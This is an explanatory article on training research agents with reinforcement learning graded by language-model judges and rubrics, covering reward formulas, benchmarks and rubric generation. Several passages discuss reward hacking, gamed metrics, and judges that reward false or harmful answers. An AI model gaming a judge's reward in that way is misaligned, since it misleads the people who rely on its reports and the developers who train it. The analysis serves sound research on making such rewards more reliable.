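# Training research agents with AI-judged rewards when no automatic check exists

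## Research tasks that no program can mark

Deep research agents are language-model systems that search the web or a library of papers, read what they find and write a long answer with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer them as products, and academic groups have released open versions. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In mathematics or programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the result with a stored answer or running the code. No such check exists for a research report, so developers have a second language model grade the report and use its grades as the reward.

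### From a question to a cited report

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of test questions drawn from survey articles. One question is whether the frequency of particular terms in a language model's training data affects its numerical reasoning when the prompt contains only a few worked examples.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open agent that could take on such a question, using four kinds of action: think, tool, answer and cite. The agent first writes out its reasoning about what to look for. It then calls a tool, perhaps to search scientific papers for work on term frequency and arithmetic. Software runs the search and adds the returned paragraphs to the text the model works from, so the next action can depend on them. The agent may search again in other words or open a web page, making up to ten tool calls in the paper's tests. Once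 it chooses to answer, it writes the report and cites the passages it found for individual claims.

ResearchQA has about eight grading criteria per question. For one question, a good report should refer to a performance gap that Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022, give examples of relevant experiments and discuss the correlation between frequency and performance. Yifei and colleagues include a sample report that scores zero out of four on the Razeghi criterion, although its opening sentence answers the question directly.

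### Why the usual checks fail

Short answers are easy to reward. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which material has a certain band gap and defect density. The only accepted answer is gallium nitride, so a program can look for those words. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes this kind of reward as a function of the agent's final answer and the stored one, such as exact match or F1, which measures word overlap.

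The same function is of little use for the report on term frequency. Two reports can share nearly all their words but reach opposite conclusions because one adds a "not". Sound reports can also have few phrases in common because they cite different experiments. ROUGE, an older measure that counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference, has the same weakness, and Yifei and colleagues note that it can be gamed.

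Unit tests are small programs that run code and check whether it returns the right output, so they cannot check prose. Software can still confirm that a report follows a required format or that a cited web address opens. Shao and colleagues reward correct formatting in their training, but a correctly formatted report may be entirely false.

A model answer by an expert looks more promising, at least if the grader can recognise a paraphrase, but a research question can have many good answers. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider it "almost impossible" to establish a standard answer to a complex research question. A grader with one reference would mark a report down for leaving out what the expert happened to include, and would give no credit for a relevant study the expert missed. Yifei and colleagues dealt with this partly by having GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model,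 rate each candidate question from 1 to 10 for how much valid answers would vary, and discarding every question rated above 4. Their questions are therefore probably easier to grade than many that users bring to a research agent.

An automatic check can be missing for different reasons. Some requests have no correct answer. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to move into a career with strong future growth and asks what to consider; two careful reports could recommend opposite things without either being wrong. Other requests have many correct answers. A report on the environmental, economic and political factors behind renewable energy in Asia can draw on many true and relevant facts, and can also get some of them wrong. Still other questions have one correct answer that is hard to confirm. Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts on 47 questions about 24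 disease-causing gene variants, some of which concern whether a variant is suitable for a therapy. Suitability is largely a matter of fact, but establishing it takes evidence from biological databases, research papers and case reports.

A specialist could expose a wrong grade on a gene variant, so a developer can improve the check by paying for more expertise. On the career question, a specialist could catch false statements about the job market, but the choice between two defensible recommendations would still be a matter of preference. Most long reports contain both claims that a specialist could check and judgments that depend on preference.

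Human graders disagree often enough to make this a practical problem. In ResearchQA, experts who compared two answers agreed 84% of the time. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found only 55% agreement when experts ranked three reports at a time on computer science questions, with ties allowed. The figures are not directly comparable, because the ranking tasks differ and ResearchQA had already excluded the most open questions. In both studies, though, a grading model trained to match human preference would have an inconsistent target.

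### How a grade changes the model

The *policy* is the model being trained, here a language model that can call search and browsing tools. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first search to the finished report. A *judge* is a language model that grades an output, and its grade is the reward in training or the score in an evaluation. Judges usually grade a report using a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for one task, and score the report on each criterion separately.

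Before training with a judge, developers usually start with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples in which GPT-5, a much stronger model, reasoned, called tools and wrote an answer. If a question had a short stored answer, they discarded every example that ended in a different one. The long reports had no stored answer to compare against, so those examples only had to follow the expected format.

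SFT for DR Tulu took 136 GPU-hours, compared with 27,000 for the final run of reinforcement learning. SFT is good at teaching the form of a tool call and the rough course of a search. But Li and colleagues point out that the model copies one particular way of breaking up a question, and that it always practises from the teacher's steps, so it never has to recover from a bad query of its own. In reinforcement learning, the policy runs its own searches and has to continue from whatever they return.

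Shao and colleagues use a variant of *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), a method that compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts on the same task. The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four reports on the term-frequency question and the judge gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6, so the scores differ from it by −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. The squares of these differences average 0.025, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.158. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. The update makes the words and tool calls in the two better rollouts more likely and those in the two worse ones less likely, pushing harder the further the advantage is from zero. Shao and colleagues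 exclude text returned by tools from the update because the policy did not write it.

A judge that overrates every report by the same amount does no harm, because the mean rises with the rewards. If all four reports receive the same grade, every distance from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Small differences can matter as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.58, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.62 produce exactly the same advantages as the example above, so random variation in a judge's grades for four nearly equal reports can become a full-sized training signal.

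An error in scoring one report also affects the others. In the table below, the judge misses a false claim in report C and gives it 0.9 instead of the correct 0.7.

| Report | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1.26 | 0.4 | −1.21 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.63 | 0.5 | −0.73 |
| C | 0.7 | +0.63 | 0.9 | +1.21 |
| D | 0.8 | +1.26 | 0.8 | +0.73 |

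Report D is still the best of the four and its grade has not changed, but its advantage falls by over 40%. Training now reinforces the report with the false claim most strongly.

### What developers have disclosed

The commercial agents that researchers test most often are OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and Perplexity Deep Research. Du and colleagues also tested xAI's Grok Deeper Search. Among tools for scientific literature, *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) lists Elicit, SciSpace Deep Review and two agents from FutureHouse. In April 2026, Google announced two new agents, both on the Gemini 3.1 Pro model (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*). Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, recommends one for speed and the other, Deep Research Max, for comprehensiveness.

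OpenAI has confirmed that it used rubrics and a model as grader to train deep research. Its launch post, *introducing deep research*, mentions only training on real-world tasks with a browser and the programming language Python, using the same reinforcement learning methods as its earlier reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025), a safety document, describes training tasks that ranged from objective ones with known answers to open-ended ones with rubrics. Responses to both kinds were graded by "a chain-of-thought model", which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The card's account of the grading does not identify the rubric writers or the grading model, or give the proportion of open-ended tasks.

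According to *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, which introduced Google's December 2025 agent, the company trained the agent to reduce hallucinations and "maximize report quality", and scaled up multi-step reinforcement learning for search. These statements don't identify the reward or specify whether people, a model or both judged the quality of the reports. They also don't specify whether the reinforcement learning covered writing as well as searching.

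Shao and colleagues disclose much more about DR Tulu. They name the judge (GPT-4.1-mini) and the model that wrote the rubrics (GPT-4.1), and they have released the training data, rubrics and code. Outsiders can study a judge-based reward in that detail for an open model like this, but these documents from OpenAI and Google don't provide enough information to do so for their products.

### The main benchmarks

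Reports are no easier to mark after training than during it, and the benchmarks that compare research agents rely on judges as well.

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues matched the mix of topics to about 44,000 real user queries and invited people with doctorates or long professional experience to propose the tasks. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes and weights criteria for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then grades the agent's report alongside a reference report from Google's research agent. The final score is the report's percentage of the two reports' combined total, so 50 means they scored equally. Du and colleagues chose this comparison because judges given one report at a time tended to give uniformly high scores. A separate procedure checks whether the cited web pages support the statements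 attached to them.

ResearchQA is far larger, with 21,400 questions from 75 fields, about 3,700 of them in the test set. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the questions from survey articles and wrote the criteria, and it also grades how fully an answer covers each criterion. The standard instructions limit answers to 250 words, so they are much shorter than the reports commercial agents normally produce.

ScholarQA-CS2, part of the AstaBench suite, uses real questions about computer science. Hwang and colleagues explain that its score is the average of four measures: the share of necessary points the report covers, the share of its paragraphs that address the question, and two measures of how well the citations support the claims.

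Developers of research agents also use HealthBench, which tests health conversations rather than research reports. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria, and a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Some criteria subtract points for harmful content, so a total score can fall below zero.

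People wrote every prompt and criterion in ResearchRubrics, with three contributors to each task. Sharma and colleagues call them experts, meaning people with a strong science or engineering background and skill in designing tasks, not specialists in each subject.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who wrote the criteria | Grading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 research tasks in 22 fields | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro; Gemini 2.5 Flash for citations |
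| ResearchQA | 21,400 questions in 75 fields | GPT-4.1-mini, partly from survey articles | GPT-4.1-mini |
| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations | 262 physicians | A language model |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 100 test and 100 development questions in computer science | An automated process with Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria | Human experts | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

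Shao and colleagues evaluated DR Tulu on all of these except ResearchRubrics, and describe the rubrics they used as human-written or human-verified. That is generous, because physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench but models wrote them for the other three. For ResearchQA, 31 annotators checked criteria in 8 of its 75 fields and judged that an answer should give at least a sentence to 87% of those they saw. A high score on ResearchQA therefore means, first of all, that GPT-4.1-mini found in the answer what it had itself listed as important. The same model also supplied DR Tulu's rewards.

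## How judgements become a reward

GRPO needs a single number for each report. The judge can give one overall grade, or it can grade each criterion of a rubric, and a formula then adds up the results. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows three terms from educational assessment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a score for each of several dimensions of quality, and an atomic rubric consists of small statements that are either true or false of the text. Rewards used in practice often mix these types.

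### One overall grade

In the simplest version, the judge reads the question and the report and returns a grade, for example from 1 to 10. Wolfe calls this direct assessment in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, and warns that judges tend to favour long responses and their own writing, and may bunch their grades in one part of the scale. Bunching is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns nothing from equal grades. A developer can also give the judge a reference answer to compare the report with.

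The OPPO AI Agent Team (2026), in *O-Researcher*, trained a research agent with a reward that comes close to this form:

reward = 0.6 × quality + 0.2 × tool use + 0.2 × format

A judge grades each report on the same four dimensions, whatever the question: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The reward combines these fixed dimensions with weighted criteria, since each grade is a weighted sum of criteria and quality is the unweighted average of the four grades.

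The other two components need no judge. A report earns the format component only if all its markup tags are closed and the final answer carries the required tag. For tool use, a program takes the smaller of two counts, searches and page visits. The score is 0 for a count below two, rises evenly from 0 at two to 1 at eight, and drops to −1 above eight. An agent that makes nine searches and nine page visits therefore scores 2 points lower on tool use than one that makes eight of each, a loss of 0.4 after weighting. If quality runs from 0 to 1, it would have to rise by two-thirds of that range to offset the loss, even if the ninth page supplied the best evidence in the report.

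Only differences within a group affect the advantage, so giving the judge's score a weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that it determines 60% of the outcome. If eight reports all have a quality of about 0.7 but differ in their number of searches, the search count accounts for most of the advantage.

The agent's score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 46.2 after SFT to 48.5 after reinforcement learning. The benchmark uses the same four grading dimensions as the reward, so the gain is not evidence that the agent improved on anything else.

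### A rubric graded one criterion at a time

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training question its own rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, which it answered without searching. One training question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. Its rubric has seven criteria, which a language model wrote and labelled by importance. Naming ethanol as the better solvent is essential, and giving additional examples is optional.

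In what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the judge considers each criterion separately and returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is then

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which cover common mistakes, have a weight of 0.9 and are worded in training so that avoiding the mistake earns credit.

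In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and returns one grade from 1 to 10. No formula combines the criteria, and nobody can tell from the grade how much each one counted. But this method needs far fewer judgements. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, and their rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so explicit aggregation takes about 120 separate judgements per question, compared with 16 for implicit aggregation.

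Other developers' methods fall in between. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the judge return a yes or no on every criterion in a single call. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, grades each criterion from 0 to 4 and takes a weighted average.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Compared with training with 1–10 grades from a judge that saw no rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also judged the HealthBench answers, but GPQA-Diamond has an answer key.

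Gunjal and colleagues also trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 held-out conversations. The policy scored 23.9% after training with the plain grade and 35.9% with implicit aggregation. Training with a judge that saw a reference answer but no rubric achieved about two-thirds of that gain, with a score of 31.7%. The rubrics behind the 35.9% were themselves written using reference answers, and rubrics written without them led to a score of 32.0%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer.

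Gunjal and colleagues also note that the usual reward for an exact answer is a special case of their formula. If a rubric has a single criterion with a weight of 1, and a program checks the answer against a stored one, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The question whose only accepted answer is gallium nitride is an example. The claim is mathematically correct, but the formula doesn't make a language model's verdicts as reliable as a string comparison, which returns the same verdict every time and isn't affected by how confident an answer sounds.

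### Two ways to count faults

Some rubrics penalise faults with negative weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights can then give a score above 1. With weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4, the sum is 6, so a perfect report, which earns 10 points, would score 10/6, or 1.67. Developers use two other formulas instead.

One divides by the positive weights alone:

first score = (weight of criteria met − weight of faults committed) / total positive weight

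*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula as the standard way to combine a rubric. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses it to evaluate research reports and explains the denominator. The best possible report earns every positive weight and no penalty, so the maximum score is 1. A bad report can score below zero.

The other formula comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It also gives credit for faults avoided, and it divides by all the weights with their signs removed:

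second score = (weight of criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total of all weights

This formula always gives a value between 0 and 1. In effect, it turns each fault into an *absence criterion*, which a report meets by avoiding something, as opposed to a *presence criterion*, which a report meets by including something. The weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' data were all positive, so the two formulas are the same there.

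On the rubric with weights 5, 3, 2 and −4, Report A meets the first two criteria and commits the fault. Its first score is (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.40, and its second is (5 + 3) / 14 = 0.571. Report B meets only the first criterion but avoids the fault, so its first score is 5 / 10 = 0.50 and its second is (5 + 4) / 14 = 0.643.

The numbers look different, but a fixed conversion connects them. Let P be the total positive weight, here 10, and N the total weight of the faults, here 4. The weight of the faults a report avoids is N minus the weight of those it commits. Substituting this in the second formula gives

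second score = (P × first score + N) / (P + N)

For Report A, that is (10 × 0.40 + 4) / 14 = 0.571. On this task, the second score is always the first multiplied by 10/14, plus 4/14. The added 4/14 cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The factor of 10/14 cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation in the same proportion. *MetaRubric* (2026) reverses this conversion by subtracting an offset and dividing by the positive weights.

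The table adds a perfect Report C, and a Report D that meets only the third criterion and commits the fault.

| Report | First score | Second score | Advantage from either | First score, clipped at 0 | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.571 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.643 | +0.18 | 0.50 | +0.07 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.000 | +1.35 | 1.00 | +1.47 |
| D | −0.20 | 0.143 | −1.47 | 0.00 | −1.33 |

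Many implementations, including the one in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which changes the advantages very slightly. If a developer leaves out the division, the second formula produces smaller updates, especially on tasks with heavy penalties.

Within a group, the rubric's total weight matters less than which criteria some reports meet and others miss. *CompoWorld* (2026) derives each criterion's contribution to a report's advantage as the criterion's weight times the difference between the report's verdict and the share of the group that met the criterion. If all the reports meet a criterion, or none does, that difference is zero and the criterion has no effect, however important it is.

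The last two columns of the table show the effect of setting negative scores to zero, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does. Report D's score rises by 0.20, which changes every advantage in the group. An even worse report that met no criterion and committed the fault would also score 0, so the policy could no longer learn that D was better.

The formulas also stop being interchangeable when other rewards are added to the rubric score. *Dr.Credit* (2026), another method for research agents, gives the rubric a weight of 0.70, citations 0.15, and format, number of searches and length 0.05 each. If Report A's citation score is 0.4 higher than Report B's and they are equal on format, searches and length, A gains a weighted lead of 0.06 from citations. With the same verdicts from the judge, A loses 0.07 on the rubric under the first formula but only 0.05 under the second, so B gets the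 higher total reward under the first and A under the second.

For the same reason, published scores need some care to interpret. A report that meets no criterion and commits no fault scores 0 on the first formula and 0.286 on the second.

### The case for separate criteria

Chen and colleagues argue that rubrics turn implicit judgements of quality into explicit standards that different evaluators can check and reproduce. For a reward that sums separate verdicts, this argument holds only if the criteria are clearer than quality as a whole, the judge applies them correctly, and the weighted sum of the verdicts equals quality.

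Criteria are often easier to judge than overall quality. For example, it is easier to decide whether an answer names ethanol as the better solvent than whether it is a good answer. But vaguely worded criteria, such as "concise" or "helpful", leave the judge with nearly as much to decide as "good" does. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy with the same generic criteria for every question, including that the response should be concise and genuinely helpful, and it did worse than policies trained with question-specific rubrics.

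Even a specific criterion can be confusing. In the released rubric for boric acid, one pitfall with a weight of −1 is worded as a requirement that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds determines the acid's solubility. An answer that avoids this mistake meets the requirement, but if the judge marks the criterion as met, the negative weight takes a point away from a correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem in training by using positive wording and positive weights.

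Compound criteria are harder to repair. In another of their rubrics, for a question about treating a patient's acidosis, one criterion requires the answer to include the patient's weight and three blood values. An answer with the weight and one blood value meets it only in part. On DEEPRUBRIC's five-point scale, the judge could give partial credit, but it would have to decide whether the missing values were minor (3) or essential (2).

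Splitting the criterion into four would make each verdict clear. Splitting suits a list of facts, but a claim and its qualification should be judged together. Suppose a therapy works only in patients with one gene variant. If one criterion covers whether the therapy works and another covers the restriction, a report that recommends the therapy to everyone earns half the credit for advice that is wrong for most patients.

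Compound criteria also lead to judging errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 36% of the cases where a training judge wrongly gave credit, the answer had met only part of the criterion. Averaging many small verdicts can also reduce the judge's error. Suppose a judge is wrong on one criterion in ten, and is too generous as often as too harsh. The standard deviation of the error is 0.32 on a single yes-or-no verdict, but falls to 0.10 when averaged over ten equally weighted criteria, provided the errors are independent. If the same fluent prose misleads the judge on all ten, averaging reduces the error much less, or not at all.

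Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on about 3,000 pairs of medical answers. One answer in each pair had a clinician's approval, and a language model had made the other worse, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they saw a rubric, and small judges improved most. This is good evidence that showing a judge the criteria helps, but it doesn't show whether separate verdicts on each criterion help, because the judges gave each answer one overall grade. The task may also have suited rubrics unusually well, since a rubric based on a good answer is likely to list the things someone would remove to spoil it.

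In a related training experiment, showing the rubric to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points, but showing it to a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the score by 0.1 points.

### When the parts do not add up

A weighted sum can give most of the reward to an answer with the wrong conclusion, as the boric acid rubric shows. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one pitfall and one optional criterion, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that names benzene as the better solvent loses 1.0 for the wrong conclusion, but if it meets every other criterion, its reward is 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A strict judge might also refuse credit for the criterion about justifying the difference between the solvents, which would lower the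 reward to 0.68.

A larger weight for the conclusion would help, but it would have to exceed all the other weights combined to guarantee that every answer with the right conclusion scores higher than every answer with the wrong one. The reward would then be close to a check on one short answer, and most research questions don't have a short answer to check.

Criteria can also depend on one another. If a report misidentifies a gene variant, a careful argument for treating that variant does not help the patient, yet a plain sum of the scores still gives credit for the argument. For this reason, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv and colleagues) adjusts the score of each criterion according to the others it depends on.

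Equally weighted criteria can also influence the reward unequally, even if the judge can tell good answers from bad. Some rewards use the judge's confidence instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between a judge's average scores for answers that met a criterion and answers that did not. With Mistral-7B as judge, this gap averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average would have about two and a half times the influence of an equally weighted criterion one standard deviation below it.

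Fan and colleagues then used the true labels to rescale the scores so that all the gaps were equal. The rewards ranked fewer answer groups entirely correctly after this change (70.3%, down from 75.3%), partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the random variation in that criterion's scores.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the sum most directly. It kept the wording of the medical criteria fixed and changed only how they produced a reward for training Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not supply the training rewards, graded both.

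| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One grade for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Summing separate verdicts produced the lowest appropriateness of the four. Using one grade for the whole rubric recovered 38% of the loss and also improved coverage, so summing caused some of the loss. It can't explain all of the loss, because every trained policy remained far below the untrained model. In science, the same two alternatives recovered at most 3.2 of the roughly 11 points lost.

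On ResearchQA, however, a policy trained with the sum scored 62.9, against 61.1 for one trained with the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which groups and rewrites the criteria. ResearchQA measures coverage, which favours a reward that sums separate points. Adding up separate points may also be a better way to judge a survey of a research field than to judge medical advice.

A stricter formula can prevent minor points from making up for a major failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. On a hard question, though, every report in the group may fail, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its criteria into a single requirement, about two-thirds of the groups had the same reward for every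 report.

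## Rubrics that models write before training

The formulas that turn a rubric into a reward require an existing rubric. People can write rubrics for a benchmark of about 100 tasks, as they did for ResearchRubrics. *DEEPRUBRIC* trained an agent on about 9,000 questions with an average of seven criteria each, or more than 60,000 criteria. At that scale, developers use a *rubric generator*, a language model that can write every rubric before training starts. But a generator that has no more information than the policy is likely to list points the policy would have made anyway, and to make the same mistakes.

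### The argument from privileged information

Shao and colleagues address this by giving the rubric generator *privileged information*, which the policy doesn't have while it works. They say this creates a "generation–verification gap", where the grader can check a report that it could not have written.

Suppose a city opened bus lanes in 2015, and a user wants to know whether they made travel faster. A model that has never read about this city cannot write a good report from memory. But if it has the city's own evaluation, which found that rush-hour bus journeys fell from 30 minutes to 26, it can easily check whether a report gives that result.

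*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states the argument formally. Each task consists of a question, a rubric and "grounding", such as a passage from a document, a reference solution or a patient's chart. The policy receives only the question, while the judge also receives the rubric, the grounding and the policy's answer.

The argument holds only if the grader has correct material that the policy lacks, and that material covers what a good report should contain.

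In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, the policy cannot search, so it lacks the grounding. A research agent can search, which makes the grader's advantage much smaller. Shao and colleagues create their initial rubrics by searching the web with the original question and giving the results to the rubric generator. The policy can run the same search and several more, so it may have read more than the generator by the time it writes its report. DEEPRUBRIC's agent also searches the document collections that the rubrics came from. The grader still has some advantage, because it starts with the relevant passages and only has to compare them with the report, while the policy has to find them among millions of others.

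The documents may also be wrong. DEEPRUBRIC's general source is a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Its pipeline checks the criteria against the retrieved passages but cannot check the passages against later events. In the bus example, suppose a 2020 university study showed that the city had taken its second set of measurements during the school holidays, and that the true saving was one minute. A judge with only the city's evaluation would mark the correct figure as wrong.

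Completeness is harder still. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which builds lists of key points from reference texts, found that cutting Wikipedia pages at an 8K limit often removed important facts about a person's life. It also combined lists from two generators, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on 75 trial questions the combined lists covered what several other models put in their answers. This suggests that the lists include the points models tend to mention, but the comparison can't reveal a point that all the models leave out.

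### Memory and reference answers

The simplest generator is given only the question. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, give an example of a rubric written this way, for a report on common network failures. Its 13 criteria require, among other things, several types of failure, their causes and symptoms, and a clear structure. One criterion deducts points for incorrect technical explanations but doesn't specify which explanations are incorrect, so the judge has to recognise them from its own knowledge.

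For the question about bus lanes, a memory-only rubric might be:

- The report gives figures for the change in bus journey times.
- It compares the effects on bus passengers and drivers.
- It explains why journey times changed.
- It discusses weaknesses in the evidence.

These are sensible requirements, but they would suit almost any city with bus lanes.

A reference answer can make the criteria more specific, and Gunjal and colleagues got better results with rubrics written from one. But a reference answer includes only the points its author chose, and the model writing the rubric may turn those choices into requirements.

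Two studies of a related training method suggest that a rubric is less restrictive than a reference answer. In this method, called distillation, a student model learns to match the predictions of a teacher model that sees information the student does not. *PaperGym* (2026) used it to train a small Qwen model to write research plans. A teacher that saw a rubric produced a better student than one that saw a reference answer, by about one point on each of two tests. Showing the teacher both did not help. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found a similar difference on ResearchQA, where the best students scored about 0.67 with rubrics and 0.64 with reference answers. However, both studies used rubrics to score the students, which probably favours a student whose teacher had seen one.

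*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses reference answers to train the rubric generator. The teacher is given the question and the reference answer. The student is given only the question, writes a rubric, and learns to match the teacher's prediction for each next word of that rubric. After training, the student can write rubrics for questions that have no reference answer. It could learn that a question about bus lanes calls for a figure, but it couldn't work out from the question that the figure is 26 minutes.

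### Rubrics from retrieved pages

A search can supply the facts themselves. Suppose that a search on the bus question returns the city's evaluation but not the later university study. The generator might then write:

- The report states that rush-hour bus journeys fell from 30 minutes to 26.
- It states that car journeys rose from 20 minutes to 21.
- It states that journey times outside the rush hour did not change.
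- It weighs the gain for bus passengers against the loss for drivers.

The table compares how the two rubrics would treat different faults, assuming the judge relies on the criteria and the evidence supplied with them.

| Fault in the report | Memory-only rubric | Evidence-based rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the fall in bus times as 30 minutes to 16 | Full credit, because the report gives a figure | Loses credit |
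| Omits that nothing changed outside the rush hour | Full credit | Loses credit |
| Doesn't discuss weaknesses in the evidence | Loses credit | Full credit |
| Repeats the saving that the later study corrected | Full credit for giving a figure | Full credit |
| Claims falsely that cycling accidents doubled | Full credit | Full credit |

Neither rubric has a criterion about cycling, so a false claim about it doesn't lower the score. The evidence-based rubric also penalizes the corrected saving. Suppose one report repeats the city's figure, and another uses the university study and correctly gives a saving of one minute. If they are otherwise equal and the four criteria have equal weights, the outdated report scores 1.00 and the correct one 0.75. GRPO would then train the policy away from the better research. Under the memory-only rubric, the correct report would probably score higher because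 it includes more about weaknesses in the evidence.

### Building the evidence before the question

A research question alone rarely shows everything a good report should cover, and the missing study is one example. DEEPRUBRIC avoids this guesswork by first building an *evidence tree*, a set of increasingly narrow questions with documents attached to each, and then deriving both the research question and the rubric from it.

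The process starts with a topic from Wikipedia or from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 turns the topic into a broad question, and a retriever finds passages about it. The model uses these passages to propose narrower questions, up to six at the first level, four at the next and three below that. The prompt requires at least one question about alternatives, one about risks or failures and one about quantitative evidence. The retriever searches for passages on each new question, and the model extracts one to three factual statements from each passage. A branch stops when it reaches a depth of three, when further questions would add little or when the retriever finds no support for them. The resulting tree of questions has about 54 on average, of which 39 are *leaves*, questions with no narrower ones below them.

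DeepSeek-V3.2 then works back up the tree. It selects about five leaves that cover different aspects of the topic and merges their questions step by step into one research question. At the same time, it writes criteria based on those leaves. About 58% of the criteria are factual and come with supporting evidence. The others, which DEEPRUBRIC calls logical, cover reasoning such as comparison or synthesis.

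For the bus lanes, one leaf might cover rush-hour journeys and another journeys at other times. The final question could then be how the lanes affected bus passengers and drivers at different times of day. A rubric could fairly require the result outside the rush hour for this question, whereas the user's original wording didn't suggest that it was needed. But the tree would still contain the wrong saving if the retriever had missed the university study.

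A second model, GPT-5.1, reviews each question and rubric together and decides whether to keep, revise or drop them. It checks whether the evidence supports the criteria, whether the rubric matches the question, and whether each criterion tests one thing without repeating another. When it rewrites a factual criterion, the new version must cite leaves that DeepSeek-V3.2 already selected and stay close to their wording, so GPT-5.1 is not supposed to add facts from memory.

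Of 9,838 candidate pairs, GPT-5.1 revised 91.5%, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged. The main reason for revision was a mismatch between question and rubric (56.4% of cases). This is surprising, since deriving both from one tree was meant to prevent that mismatch.

During training, the judge sees the question, the report and one criterion at a time, with the supporting evidence if the criterion is factual. It grades the report on each criterion from 0 to 4. A 4 means the report covers every essential part correctly, a 1 means its treatment is mostly generic, and a 0 means the required content is missing or incorrect. A policy that guesses a figure wrongly therefore scores no lower on that criterion than one that leaves it out.

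### How the rubric sources compare

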